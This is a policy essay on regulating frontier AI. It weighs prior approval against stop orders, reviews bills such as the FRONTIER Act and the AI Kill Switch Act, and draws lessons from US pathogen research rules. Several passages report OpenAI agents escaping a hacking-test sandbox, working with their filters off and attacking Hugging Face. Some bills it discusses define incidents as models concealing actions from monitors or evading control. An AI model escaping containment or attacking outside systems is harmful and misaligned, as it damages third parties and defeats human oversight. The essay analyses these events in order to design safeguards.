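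The state laws' reporting rules exempt deception only when it occurs during tests designed to elicit it. This sensibly protects research on model organisms, since researchers would otherwise have to report every experiment that worked. The FRONTIER Act keeps the exception but makes any "loss of control" an incident, even if nobody is hurt. The bill does not define the phrase, but the Hugging Face attack would probably have been reportable under it. After the attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam called for adding language on containment to the bill (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

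### When one experiment serves two purposes

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a safety evaluation. A blanket exemption for safety testing would have let that evaluation go ahead without approval, although the attack is the best-known failure that the approval requirement is meant to prevent. OpenAI could have claimed the exemption honestly, because it had a good safety reason to measure how well its models could hack.

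A developer can also use tests of a model's hacking ability to improve that ability. It can record the scores from a test such as ExploitGym to measure the model, or use them to adjust the model's weights, which is reinforcement learning. The tasks, the chips and the agents' behaviour can be identical in both cases, and a company can decide after a test to train on the attempts it collected.

Kwon and Casper warn that strict rules separating research from internal use could discourage legitimate research, and that loose rules would be easy to exploit.

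A regulator could avoid some of these arguments by looking at what the developer does, not why. It could ask whether the weights change, whether the model can reach the internet and how many agents run at once. Logs and inspections can help answer those questions, but they are much less useful for determining a researcher's intentions. A rule that exempted all tests with fixed weights would still have to keep the containment requirements, because agents can escape during a test even if their weights don't change.

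### Alternatives to a blanket exemption

Officials could review safety experiments faster than other applications. With a five-day review, the team with six experiments would finish in 114 days instead of 264. For applications built on licensed models, ControlAI proposes automatic approval when a submission is substantially similar to an existing licence and involves no significant gain in capability. Companies would have a strong incentive to label ordinary research as safety work to get the faster review, and officials with a longer queue would read each application less carefully. Officials could discourage mislabelling by auditing some experiments afterwards. If they checked a random 10% and a company had mislabelled 40, they would have about a 1.5% chance of missing all 40, assuming they recognised every mislabelled experiment they checked.

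Standing approval would remove the wait for familiar work. Officials would describe a class of experiments in advance, such as hacking tests against fictional targets with up to 50 agents, fixed weights, continuous monitoring and no internet connection. Any developer that met the conditions could start at once and notify the agency. Model organisms could have a separate class, with a ban on using them for other work. A company might abuse standing approval by splitting a large experiment into several that each met the limits, or by keeping the results and training on them later. It might also wrongly believe that it met the conditions. OpenAI would have made this mistake if it had declared its sandbox sealed.

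For that reason, standing approval should lapse automatically when a model gets past its containment. OpenAI's staff noticed forbidden internet access in late May, so this rule would have required the company to stop and explain itself to officials about six weeks before the attack. The rule would fail if staff did not recognise the breach or managers decided not to report it, so the penalty for hiding a breach should be much larger than the penalty for the breach itself.

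Secure shared facilities would help researchers who cannot afford their own containment. A government or university consortium could run an isolated data centre where approved researchers study powerful models lent by developers. Californian law already provides for planning a public computing cluster, CalCompute, but CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) notes that the provisions take effect only if the legislature funds them. CalCompute is mainly meant to widen access to computing, and a facility for dangerous experiments would need much stricter security. Developers could abuse a shared facility by lending only their older or better-behaved models, and a company could present commercial research as safety work to get subsidised chips. A facility that held several developers' weights would also be an unusually valuable target for thieves. It should have closer supervision than an ordinary laboratory,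 so New York's complete exemption for Empire AI would be a poor example to follow.

The most promising option is to exempt small developers and safety researchers from fees but not from containment. ControlAI suggests a regulator funded by the companies it oversees, and Illinois will charge large developers a share of its agency's costs, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An approval law could waive such fees for the university group and provide free help with applications, while still requiring isolation, monitoring and incident reports for any model with dangerous abilities. A large company might move its experiments to a small subsidiary or a friendly university to avoid the fees, but the government would lose only revenue, because the safety requirements would still apply.

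Help with fees would not solve every small developer's problem, because containment can cost more than the fees. The containment requirements could depend on what the model can do, so the university group would have little to pay for while its models were weak. If one of them later matched today's frontier models at hacking, the group would need to isolate it properly or move the work to a shared facility, even if the training run had cost only $3.5 million.

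## Stopping a dangerous model instead of approving every one

An approval rule delays every developer it covers, including those whose next model would harm nobody. The main alternative is to let developers work without approval and order them to stop when something looks dangerous. Safety researchers and small companies then need no exemption, because they lose no time unless an official acts against them. But officials have to learn of the danger, gather enough evidence to satisfy the law and issue the order before the harm happens.

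### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American version is section 8 of the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The July 2026 House text would let the Secretary of Commerce halt or limit a frontier developer's work on a frontier model, whether the company is developing it, offering it to outsiders or using it internally. The power would cover frontier developers of every size, so even a private laboratory with no products could receive an order. It may not apply early in a training run, because the bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A developer that hasn't yet used that many could argue that no such model exists.

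To act, the Secretary must find that the activity presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident, which is the same threshold California uses. The model must contribute to the harm by helping someone make a weapon, by committing a cyber attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. "Imminent" is defined as "present or impending". Read literally, that would let the Secretary act on a risk that exists today even if the disaster might be a year away. A developer would argue that this reading makes the word almost meaningless, and a court might agree.

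A full finding takes time, so the Secretary can begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. Normally the developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem. The Secretary can skip both if the danger is too close, but must explain why in writing. The order takes effect when the developer receives it, and the slowest possible timetable from then on looks like this:

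| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer receives the provisional order |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to decide, if the request came on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. But the Secretary also makes the final decision and can choose the officer who runs the hearing. If the decision comes on day 40, the department has five days to issue a final order, which must include a written statement of the facts and reasons. If the department has published methods for judging such risks, it must also apply them.

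A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts. The Secretary must also lift the order once the developer meets its conditions or the risk has passed. Under a licence, the developer has to justify continuing instead, and if the licence expires, it must stop until it has made its case again.

The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, DC, but the order normally stays in force during the case. The judge can overturn it only if it is "arbitrary, capricious", an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, so the judge would not decide afresh whether the model is dangerous. No court can review a provisional order until there is a final order, except on a claim that the law is unconstitutional. A Secretary could therefore stop a developer's work for 45 days, then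 let the order lapse without ever defending it in court. The bill limits this by forbidding a second provisional order on the same facts and requiring the Secretary to send Congress every order within three days.

The Secretary could issue a narrow order, such as one that forbids hacking tests on any machine connected to the internet but leaves the rest of the company's work alone. An order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs, so a company could not easily use distillation to get round it. Each day of disobedience could cost up to $10 million, and a person who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

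Rep. Trahan's office explains that no other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, and the clause names the President too. It would rule out improvised measures such as the June export controls if the government justified them by that risk, but perhaps not if it gave a different reason.

### How officials would find out

The July bill would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online essay about the bill, points out that three of the four kinds of incident require no harm, but that the government can act only on large events. The Commerce Department might therefore receive a worrying report and have no legal basis for an order.

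The largest developers would also have an independent verification organisation, which must report any imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours of identifying it. Smaller frontier developers would not have one. Employees could fill part of the gap, but ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The government would also need staff to read the reports. The bill gives a new under secretary many duties, from writing safety standards to licensing verifiers, but *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that it does little to set up an office to carry them out.

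### Anthropic's draft

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft's thresholds for harm are similar to those in the FRONTIER Act, but the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could stop a model. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary act first, and the developer can sue afterwards.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the outside evaluators. The department would have to make its own detailed case that the model was dangerous. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the power covers a model's "release or use", and no other agency could suspend a model. "Use" could include use by the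 developer's own staff, but this is less certain than under the FRONTIER Act, which names internal use.

Safety advocates strongly disliked the draft. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that it tells the court to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model alone. He also thought the draft would probably make it harder than it is today to get a court order against a frontier model, because it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risk. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI criticized the provisions on evaluators, who could certify themselves. He expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Bullock does not oppose stop orders in general, and Capitol Releases quotes him calling the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI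 safety bill ever introduced".

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it. He suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other complaints. His reply left the court procedure unchanged. Hashim says the draft has good provisions on company security and, unlike the FRONTIER Act, ways of handling failed containment and automated AI research. He thinks Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself from an executive branch that had already targeted the company.

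The critics are right that the one-sided instruction to the court is hard to defend. Anthropic has a better argument for involving a judge, because the July FRONTIER Act lets one official halt a company's work for 45 days with almost no outside check. A law could meet both concerns by letting the Secretary act immediately and requiring a judge to confirm the order within, say, a week.

### Other bills

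The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order large AI companies to shut their systems down. The companies would have to maintain the technical ability to do so. The Secretary could give the order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, not on a credible warning alone. Covered incidents include a model concealing its actions from a monitor, escaping its operator's control, or causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and if the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the order would stand. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Disobeying the order could cost it $20 million a day.

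This bill would probably not cover a purely internal model. It applies to companies that offer the technology to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, it would not cover even a new product until that product had a year of sales, though a court might treat all of a company's models as one technology. The bill also excludes anything that happens during "structured testing", where most of the known incidents of 2026 began.

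Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account from September, before the senators had published any text. Companies could challenge a decision in federal court, but the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have. The account does not describe any power over internal use.

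Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The announcement from Jacobs' office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), promises "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". It mentions neither internal use nor the burden of proof. Maloy's statement that developers should show they have done their homework before a system "go[es] into wide use" suggests that she, at least, was thinking mainly about release.

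Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the new version no longer overrides stronger state laws and remains less prescriptive than its two main rivals, a fuller draft of the SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. All three bills would let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act's July text appeared to bar states from requiring approval as a condition of training a model, so dropping that provision would leave states free to require it.

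| Proposal | Does the power cover internal use? | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Yes, explicitly | The Secretary must show adequate evidence of an imminent catastrophic risk, at a hearing the department runs |
| Anthropic's draft | Possibly, through the word "use" | The Commerce Department must convince a court before any order |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably not, if the model is purely internal | The Secretary must determine that an incident has already occurred |
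| Senate draft, September | Only release, on the reported terms | Undecided; a company could challenge a decision in court |
| SAFE AI Act, November announcement | Not specified | Not specified |

### Whether an order could have stopped the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Suppose the FRONTIER Act had already been in force, and suppose OpenAI had recognised one of the earlier events as a reportable loss of control. The time left for officials to act would have depended on which event OpenAI chose:

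| Event that started the 72 hours | Report due | Time before the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet, 26 May | 29 May | 43 days |
| Staff investigate a security alert, 27 June | 30 June | 11 days |
| OpenAI finds the intrusion after the crash, about 5 July | 8 July | 3 days |
| OpenAI learns that its agents attacked Hugging Face, 20 July | 23 July | None; the attack had ended ten days earlier |

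A provisional order without notice could have arrived in time in the first three cases, but the Secretary is much less likely to have issued one. The notes and forbidden internet access that staff noticed in May fell far short of a material risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The case for an order was stronger by early July, because agents with their hacking filters off had taken control of an internal service. But officials cleared GPT-5.6 for broad launch on 8 July, and a report of a crashed software service might not have alarmed them.

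The July bill makes narrow orders unnecessarily hard to issue. It requires the same finding for every order, so the Secretary would need evidence of a possible catastrophe just to make OpenAI turn on its monitors. A lower standard for short restrictions that burden the developer little would have worked much better in early July. OpenAI restarted the tests even though it knew about the intrusion, and an outside order could have made a difference at that point.

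The AI Kill Switch Act would have helped less. OpenAI could have argued that the Act's exclusion for structured testing covered everything that happened. Lieu's definition of red-teaming, one form of such testing, requires a controlled environment. The government could therefore have answered that the exclusion ended when the agents got out, but by then the attack would have been under way.

### How quickly a developer can stop

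Once OpenAI knows about a problem, it can stop quickly. It suspended some reinforcement learning in August. It also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Its November safety document, *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

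In the Hugging Face attack, agents took roughly 17,600 actions over three days, or about one every 15 seconds. At that rate, they would take two or three more in the 35 seconds after a halt order. But in July, OpenAI stopped the tests 11 days after the agents regained internet access. Nearly all of that delay came from failing to notice or understand the problem, so faster shutdown equipment alone would have changed little.

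Halting a model's output in 35 seconds also doesn't remove programs that its agents have left on other people's servers, or stop a copy of the weights that someone else is running. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues that a shutdown law depends on whether anyone has tested the procedure. OpenAI's pauses offer some reassurance, because the company has stopped frontier work and restarted it. But OpenAI chose to pause, and a stop order would matter most for a company that wanted to continue.

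### When approval is worth its cost

A simple calculation helps to compare the two approaches. Let p be the chance that a model is dangerous and H the harm it would do if nobody caught it in time. Let d be the chance of catching it in time under prior approval, e the chance under stop orders, and c the cost of reviewing one model. The expected loss per model is p × H × (1 − d) + c under approval and p × H × (1 − e) under stop orders. Approval does better when:

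p × H × (d − e) > c

Suppose one model in a thousand is dangerous, the harm would be $100 billion, and approval raises the chance of catching it by 0.3. Then approval is worth having if a review costs less than 0.001 × $100 billion × 0.3, or $30 million. Changing one assumption at a time moves the answer a long way:

| Assumption | Break-even cost per model |
|---|---|
| Starting values | $30 million |
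| One model in 10,000 is dangerous | $3 million |
| The harm is $1 billion | $300,000 |
| The harm is $1 trillion | $300 million |
| Approval adds only 0.1 to the chance of catching it | $10 million |
| Approval catches no more than stop orders do | Zero |

Nobody has measured p or d − e, and reasonable people could disagree about p by a factor of a hundred. The cost is easier to estimate. A review as long as METR's assessment of Anthropic would cost about $250,000 if each reviewer cost $400,000 a year. The illustrative application in the discussion of small developers adds $2 million. Leaving 10,000 chips idle for a 30-day review, at $2 an hour each, would add $14.4 million. The total of about $17 million is below $30 million, so approval would pay for itself on the starting values. With 100,000 idle chips, the total would be about $146 million, and approval would not pay for itself unless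 the developer applied early or found other work for the chips.

Reviewing every internal version looks much worse. Suppose a developer's two base models a year carry a combined risk of 0.002, and officials instead review all 26 versions built from them. If the risk is spread evenly across the versions, reviewing each one is worthwhile only if it costs less than about $2.3 million. The application and the reviewers' time would cost nearly that much, even without any delay.

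The formula leaves out mistaken refusals. If officials wrongly blocked 1% of safe models, each worth $3 billion, the expected loss would be about $30 million per model, cancelling the whole benefit in the starting case. The formula also treats p as fixed, although developers who expect a review may build safer models, which favours approval. Finally, it counts each model separately. A model that helps to train its successors could pass a hidden flaw to all of them, so the loss from missing it once might far exceed H.

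The calculation is even less reliable when the possible harms are very large. If H includes the permanent loss of control over AI, almost any review looks worthwhile, and the result depends on a probability that nobody can estimate well.

The gap between d and e is the part a legislature can most easily change. For example, if approval would catch 60% of dangerous models, better incident reports, resident inspectors and automatic alerts might raise the share that stop orders catch from 30% to 50%. The break-even cost would then fall from $30 million to $10 million. Some of those measures would improve approval too, but stop orders depend on them more, because officials may otherwise have no reason to look at a model under a stop-order law.

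## What biology's approval rules for dangerous research show

No government has yet required approval for AI development, so anyone comparing approval with stop orders has to guess at the probabilities. Biology offers some experience, because the United States already controls certain research before it produces anything to sell. It regulates who may hold select agents, which are pathogens and toxins officially listed as dangerous. It also reviews gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties, when it could produce a pathogen that spreads more easily or causes worse disease.

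### Select agents

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program. Congress gave the program most of its present powers in 2002, after someone mailed anthrax to journalists and politicians. It covers anyone who possesses, uses or transfers a select agent, regardless of who funds the work.

CDC decides which human pathogens to list by considering how badly they harm people, how they spread, and whether treatments and vaccines work. An entry can cover a single strain of a pathogen. CDC lists a strain of mpox that kills about 10% of the people it infects, but not the milder strain that caused the 2022 outbreak, according to *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

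A laboratory that wants to hold a listed agent must register, stating which agents it will hold, in which rooms and for what work. It must also write safety and security plans for inspectors to review, and its staff need background checks, known as security risk assessments. Registration works much like a licence for an AI developer. Researchers at a registered facility can carry out most experiments without asking again.

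A few experiments need separate approval even at a registered facility. The current regulations, in the online edition eCFR, name three kinds:

- giving a select agent resistance to a drug, if the agent is not known to acquire that resistance naturally and the change could make disease harder to control;
- making DNA with the genes for a toxin so strong that less than 100 billionths of a gram per kilogram of body weight kills half the animals that receive it;
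- combining the virus that causes COVID-19 with genes that make the original SARS virus harmful, or the reverse.

According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Restricted Experiments Guidance*, only the genes for botulinum toxin currently meet the second description. Researchers apply for approval in writing and include supporting scientific information. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can revoke an approval, or the whole facility's registration, if the facility breaks the rules.

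The CDC added the SARS combinations to the list in November 2021, seven months after an institution voluntarily told officials it was planning such work. The programme still did not cover a 2022 Boston University experiment that combined two strains of the COVID-19 virus, because the experiment used nothing from the original SARS virus.

CDC left the COVID-19 virus itself off the list. The virus had become too common to control by registering everyone who held it. Listing it would have required laboratories to report every positive patient sample, and only registered facilities with vetted staff could have worked on treatments. In an emergency, the law lets officials exempt people from these rules for at most 60 days, but the pandemic had lasted more than two years by the time of GAO's report.

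### Inspections, accidents and costs

The Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for 2024 gives these figures:

| Measure | Number in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Registered facilities | 230 |
| Inspections | 196 |
| Active security assessments of individuals | 8,902 |
| People denied access | 18 |
| Thefts reported | 0 |
| Losses reported | 9 |
| Releases reported | 273 |
| Registrations suspended or revoked | 0 |

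Eight of the nine losses were record-keeping errors, and the facility recovered the material in the ninth. None of the 273 releases caused illness or spread outside a laboratory. Facilities still reported them, so officials learn about containment failures even when nobody is hurt. These results are reassuring, but they don't reveal how many accidents the programme prevented, because nobody knows how the same laboratories would have behaved without it.

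The figures imply that an average facility is inspected about every 14 months. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, inspectors in 2025 took an average of 19 business days to issue a final report and met their 30-day target 88% of the time.

The rules have also made research more expensive. A 2010 presidential order (reproduced by CustomsMobile) acknowledged concerns that the cost and complexity of compliance could discourage legitimate work. It attributed these problems to poor coordination between departments, whose practices and inspections varied. The order also created a "Tier 1" category for the agents at greatest risk of deliberate misuse. About half of registered facilities now hold a Tier 1 agent.

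In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on Select Agent Research in the United States*, Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) tried to measure the harm to research by counting papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the new laws. The field had more papers and more authors after 2002, but each paper took roughly two to five times as much research funding. The rules probably explain only part of this increase, because biodefence budgets rose sharply after the anthrax attacks, and a field that expands so fast is likely to get less from each extra dollar. Still, the evidence doesn't support the strongest fear about licensing, that researchers would abandon the subject.

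### Gain-of-function research before 2025

The government began reviewing gain-of-function work because of two influenza studies that scientists announced in 2011 and published in 2012. The researchers altered H5N1 bird flu, which rarely passes between people, until it could travel through the air between ferrets, whose respiratory systems are similar to ours. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) explains the case for the studies, which was that they identified mutations that might let the virus spread more easily among people. The objection was that a laboratory now held a virus with those mutations. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reports that H5N1 researchers voluntarily stopped work until January 2013 while the argument continued.

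Two unrelated accidents in 2014 made officials more cautious. CDC staff sent live anthrax to another laboratory, believing it was dead, and researchers at the Food and Drug Administration found forgotten vials of smallpox in a cold room. That autumn the government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, identified 21 affected projects.

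The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services introduced a review framework. Agencies had to refer a proposed project to a departmental group if it was "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". The group asked, among other things, whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question. Its advice did not bind the agency. In an article summarised by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Klotz and Koblentz called the principles reasonable but thought the process needed strengthening.

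From 2017 to September 2022, the group reviewed three projects. Two were bird flu studies that the 2014 pause had interrupted, and NIH let them continue with extra reporting. The group was willing to accept the third with more safeguards, but NIH funded only a revised version that avoided enhanced pathogens. The process may have led to a safer experiment without anyone rejecting the project.

It is unclear whether three projects were too few. The group could review only what a funder sent it, and GAO found no standard for "reasonably anticipated". One expert said the phrase could mean that a dangerous result was more likely than not, or that it was certain. NIH officials called the criteria well defined, but the NIH institute that handled most of this work had told staff in its own written guidance to refer doubtful cases.

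A grant to EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit that studied bat coronaviruses, shows how much depended on that first decision. NIH judged that the project fell outside the framework because nobody had shown that the viruses could infect people. NIH added a sensible precaution only after the team had built hybrid viruses and described them in a progress report. It required work on those viruses to stop if they grew faster by a set amount.

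In May 2024 the White House announced a broader policy that would send more studies to special review, though it was narrower than an earlier proposal (*White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, 2024, reprinted from *Science* by the University of Nebraska Medical Center). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter rules, gave it an A minus (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). He thought it much clearer than the old guidance but regretted that the public would get so little detail about the experiments.

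### The rules since May 2025

A year later, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and write a new policy. NIH suspended projects in June 2025. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, the government paused 40 projects. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some antibody research also stopped.

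The White House missed its 2025 deadline for the new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The policy is dated 20 July 2026 and came out later that month, more than 14 months after the order.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) combines a ban with an approval system. It prohibits federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes and "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist vaccines or treatments, and recreating an extinct one. If a project only might produce such an outcome, an independent board must review it before an agency can fund it. The board should normally take no more than 90 days,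 or 30 in urgent cases.

Researchers must keep checking their work after it starts. If it may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, they must stop immediately and notify the funder and their institution within 24 hours. Researchers who fail to recognise and report this can lose their federal funding for up to five years. The board may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which researchers said their projects raised no concern.

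NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the flagged projects paused until agencies issued detailed instructions and set up the board. It gives two deadlines for those instructions, 120 days in one passage and 180 days in another. By the earlier deadline, 17 November 2026, a project suspended in June 2025 would have been paused for 17 months.

### Funding, definitions and secrecy

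Both the old framework and the new policy work mainly through grants, so a company that pays for its own experiments and holds no select agent can avoid review. The 2026 policy requires institutions that receive federal life-science funding to report such work even when it is privately funded, but it only encourages other institutions to adopt similar procedures. White House officials could not tell GAO how much of the research was privately funded. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all of it would require further legislation.

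Vague definitions have caused both lax and excessive control. Officials reviewed three projects in almost five years under one vaguely worded rule, and paused 40 in one year under a 2025 order that was also vague. The counts are not strictly comparable because the 2025 order covered more kinds of research, but they suggest that the outcome can depend heavily on which officials apply the definitions.

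Experts still disagree about the 2026 definition. Lipsitch said officials could implement it in ways that ranged "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The biosecurity specialist Gigi Gronvall, quoted by 虎嗅网, is more critical and thinks the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology objects that the broad categories could weaken the country's response to outbreaks.

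More evidence may not settle the debate over such research. GAO interviewed eight experts, who split evenly on whether the research had helped produce vaccines and treatments. None of the publications GAO reviewed identified an outbreak that had definitely resulted from it, though one expert was convinced that COVID-19 had. After 14 years of debate about a fairly small set of experiments, specialists still disagree about the benefits and about whether the research caused COVID-19.

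Secrecy made the reviews harder to trust. The department would not publish the reviewers' qualifications, partly because staff had received threats, and GAO could not judge whether the group had the expertise it needed. In January 2026, GAO found that the department still did not tell the public how many higher-risk projects it supported or what safeguards it required. The new board must name its members and publish an annual report on its recommendations, which would be a clear improvement if it does both.

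### Comparing pathogens with AI models

Anthropic loosely modelled the safety levels in its original 2023 scaling policy on biosafety levels, the containment standards for laboratories. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2024) proposes adapting the older American rules on "dual use research of concern", meaning legitimate research that someone could directly misuse. Under those rules, scientists identified worrying projects and their institutions assessed the risks. An AI version would depend on developers to recognise danger in their own work, which OpenAI failed to do in the summer of 2026.

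In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reject the general approach. They argue that governments will find it hard to restrict powerful AI to a few organizations as training gets cheaper, and that trying would leave society dependent on a small number of developers. Their argument is strong against a rule about who may possess a model, but weaker against a rule about what a few frontier developers do with models nobody else has yet. Once copies of a model were widespread, a possession rule would face the difficulty the CDC had with COVID-19.

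The government's biology policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even when the aim is to design a new pathogen, unless the work involves a foreign country or institution of concern. The rules apply once a researcher plans to make the organism. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the White House will convene a group to monitor the combination of AI and biology. Drawing the line at laboratory work makes some sense for pathogens, because a design on a computer can't infect anyone, but an AI agent can do harm without any laboratory step, for example by breaking into a company's servers.

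Scientists can name a pathogen and test for it, so a laboratory can tell whether it holds one. A new AI model can't be identified this way, and its developer may not know what it can do. The closest equivalent to a list is a compute threshold, which is equally easy to apply but goes out of date faster. A rule based on dangerous abilities would resemble the seven outcomes in the 2026 biology policy. It would cover unfamiliar dangers, but officials and developers would argue about which models it applied to. Biology still relies on both approaches, since the 2026 policy left the select agent list in force.

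**Samples and files.** A facility can detect a missing vial by counting its stock, but an inventory would not reveal the theft of a model's weights, because copying them leaves the original in place. Counting can also miss the theft of a pathogen, since a thief can grow a new stock of bacteria from a tiny sample. But using a stolen pathogen still requires a laboratory and someone skilled enough to handle it, while using stolen weights requires only suitable chips. AI rules would therefore have to rely more on network controls and tamper-proof records of access.

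Conditions on grants would hardly affect frontier developers, which pay for their training runs from investment and sales. A government could attach conditions to its own AI contracts, but a company could avoid them by declining the contracts. In this respect the select agent programme is a much better model, because it also applies to privately funded laboratories.

A biologist usually proposes a project, waits for a decision and then works on it for years. An AI developer that makes a new internal version of its model every two weeks would make six during one 90-day review. The approval system for gain-of-function research has never handled anything like that volume, so its record is weak evidence of whether an agency could keep up with several such companies.

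### What an AI regulator could copy

Site registration would transfer well to AI. The select agent programme inspects 230 facilities, and Epoch AI was tracking 86 large data centres in September 2026, so the number of AI sites should be manageable. An AI register would need to include the places where a company stores model weights and runs its agents, even if it trains its models elsewhere, and should list the work done at each site, as biology's register does.

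Security checks on staff are also practical, at least for people who can copy weights or change a model's safeguards. The biology programme has active assessments for an average of 39 people per facility. A frontier developer might need to assess many more, which would be a reason to restrict access before starting the checks. The checks reduce the risk from malicious insiders, but not the risk that agents escape.

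The restricted experiments are the most useful precedent for prior approval. Registered laboratories do most of their work freely and ask permission only for a few named procedures. An AI law could likewise require approval for testing a model's hacking ability with the filters off on any system that might reach the internet, and for giving a model the authority to launch its own large training runs. Officials can define both by what the developer does, without predicting how the model will behave. The agency would need the power to add a procedure to the list provisionally within days. Adding the SARS combinations took seven months, and a developer making a new version every two weeks would have made 15 in that time.

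AI lawmakers could also borrow two of biology's reporting duties. Laboratories must report releases even when nobody falls ill, whereas California's AI law probably did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. The 2026 biology policy requires researchers to stop and notify officials when a result is more dangerous than they expected. A similar duty in an AI law would work better if it named the triggering events, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission, instead of repeating a phrase as vague as "significant negative societal consequences".

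## How developers and foreign rivals would respond

Biologists kept studying anthrax and Ebola after the United States tightened its rules for such research in 2002, although each paper cost more to produce. AI developers would probably continue their work too, but they have more ways to adjust it to avoid a rule. A company can choose the size of a training run, how long to keep a model private, and what to call the work the model does. The rule also would not bind its foreign competitors.

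### Incentives under each kind of rule

If governments required approval only for release, companies would still release most models that customers would pay well for, because they need revenue. But they would have a reason to skip some releases, and to use a model for as much research as possible while officials reviewed it. The gap between internal and public models would probably widen.

The gap between the models companies use internally and those they release may be widening anyway. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on 24 November that staff at both companies were worried about releasing their models. A company that shared this fear might never apply for approval and could keep using the models for research.

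The release delays of June 2026 are the closest thing to a test of how developers would respond, but they provide little evidence. OpenAI was running hacking tests that included GPT-5.6 Sol around the time the government was limiting the model's launch, so the delay did not stop work inside the company. But no public figures compare staff use before and during the delay, and two weeks was probably too short for OpenAI to change its plans.

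A rule on training encourages developers to use smaller or split runs and to continue training models that already have approval. It could also push developers who do apply towards larger runs. If every review took a month regardless of the run's size, a developer that planned four runs in a year, each somewhat larger than the last, would lose four months. It would lose only one month if it combined them into one very large run. Officials would then have to assess a bigger jump in ability, and their main evidence, tests of the previous model, would be a worse guide to the next. Faster reviews for modest steps would reduce this incentive.

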